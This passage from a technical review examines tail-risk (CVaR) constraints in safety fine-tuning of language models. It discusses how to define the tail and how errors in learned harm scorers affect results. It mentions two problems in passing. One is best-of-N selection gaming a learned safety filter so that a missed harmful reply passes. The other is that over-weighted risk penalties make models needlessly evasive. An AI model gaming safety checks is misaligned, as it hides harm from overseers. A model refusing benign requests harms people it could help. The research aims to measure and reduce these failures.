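Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep the drift penalty outside the risk measure. They replace Safe RLHF's limit on expected cost with a required improvement across the distribution. Let $Q_\pi(u)$ be the cost that a fraction $u$ of the model's replies do not exceed. The constraint is

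$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\big(Q_{\pi_0}(u)-Q_\pi(u)\big)_+\,du\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w(u)$ determine how much each part of the cost distribution counts. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the highest costs gives CVaR.

The formula counts only improvements, so a model can satisfy it even if some costs rise. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, for example, it could reduce costs by 20 across the lower half of the distribution and raise them by any amount in the worst tenth. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee lower risk only if costs do not rise elsewhere in the distribution. They report that such increases typically shrink towards zero during training.

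Tests of the method used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, with three random seeds. The cost model classified 55% of replies as safe after imitation alone, 93% after Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weights. With equal weights, the share was 92%, no better than with Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, a trade-off expected from a risk term. It also scored lower on helpfulness.

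The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. Weights that increased smoothly towards the tail did somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini judged the exponential version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

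### Tails over prompts, replies or both

For a driving policy, the tail consists of the worst trips. A language model's bad replies can come from particular prompts or from chance, so the designer has to decide what the tail covers. Suppose model A always gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 100 and never to the others, while model B gives a harmful reply to every prompt with probability 1%. With a cost of 1 for each harmful reply, the CVaR for the worst tenth is:

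| Tail over | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Prompts, after averaging over replies | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Prompts and replies together | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Liu and colleagues use the first definition, which favours model A. Chaudhary and colleagues train on a mixture of prompts and replies but report results for the worst prompts. Chittepu and colleagues combine prompts and replies, so their limit cannot distinguish the two models, even though the models fail in different ways. Anyone who finds model A's bad prompt gets a harmful reply every time, while someone who sends model B any prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

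The choice also affects whether a risk term can change the best policy. A model that could treat every prompt separately would do best by optimising its reply to each one, regardless of the weight on the worst prompts. A tail over prompts therefore matters only because one network has to handle them all. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion for training on pairwise preferences, where risk over prompts changes only the course of training, while risk over groups of annotators or a competing model's replies changes the solution. In their experiments, risk over a competing model's replies improved safety without significantly reducing how often judges preferred the trained model's replies.

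Results also depend on which prompts the tester uses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a tail by the model, the measure and the distribution of prompts together. It found such tails in all ten open-weight models it tested and in two frontier models, although it tested the frontier models only for excessively long replies.

For agents that carry out tasks in several steps, the tail again covers whole runs. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a budget for the tail risk of a workflow. In tests with four language models under attack, using a larger budget or averaging over a larger tail let the agents complete more of their tasks but also allowed more dangerous steps. The paper recommends averaging over roughly the worst 5% of runs.

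### A cost that is itself a learned model

In the robot experiments, a simulator or sensor measured the safety cost. For language models, another neural network usually estimates the cost, and it can be wrong. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly classified between 85% and 96% of test replies as safe or unsafe, and picked the more harmful of two replies about 75% of the time. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the scheme to models that handle images as well as text, also relies on a learned cost.

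These errors matter more as harmful replies become rarer. If 2% of replies are harmful and the cost model classifies 95% of both kinds correctly, 72% of the replies it flags are harmless. A risk term that concentrates on the highest costs may then apply much of its penalty to harmless replies and make the model needlessly evasive. It also has no effect on harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows how choosing the highest-reward reply among those that pass a learned safety filter can select a harmful reply that the filter missed.

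*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also starts from the problem that automatic harm scores are not guaranteed to match human judgement. It derives bounds on CVaR that hold for a finite sample. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several replies to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but leave this to future work. That would be expensive for rare harms, since almost all the replies people read would be harmless.
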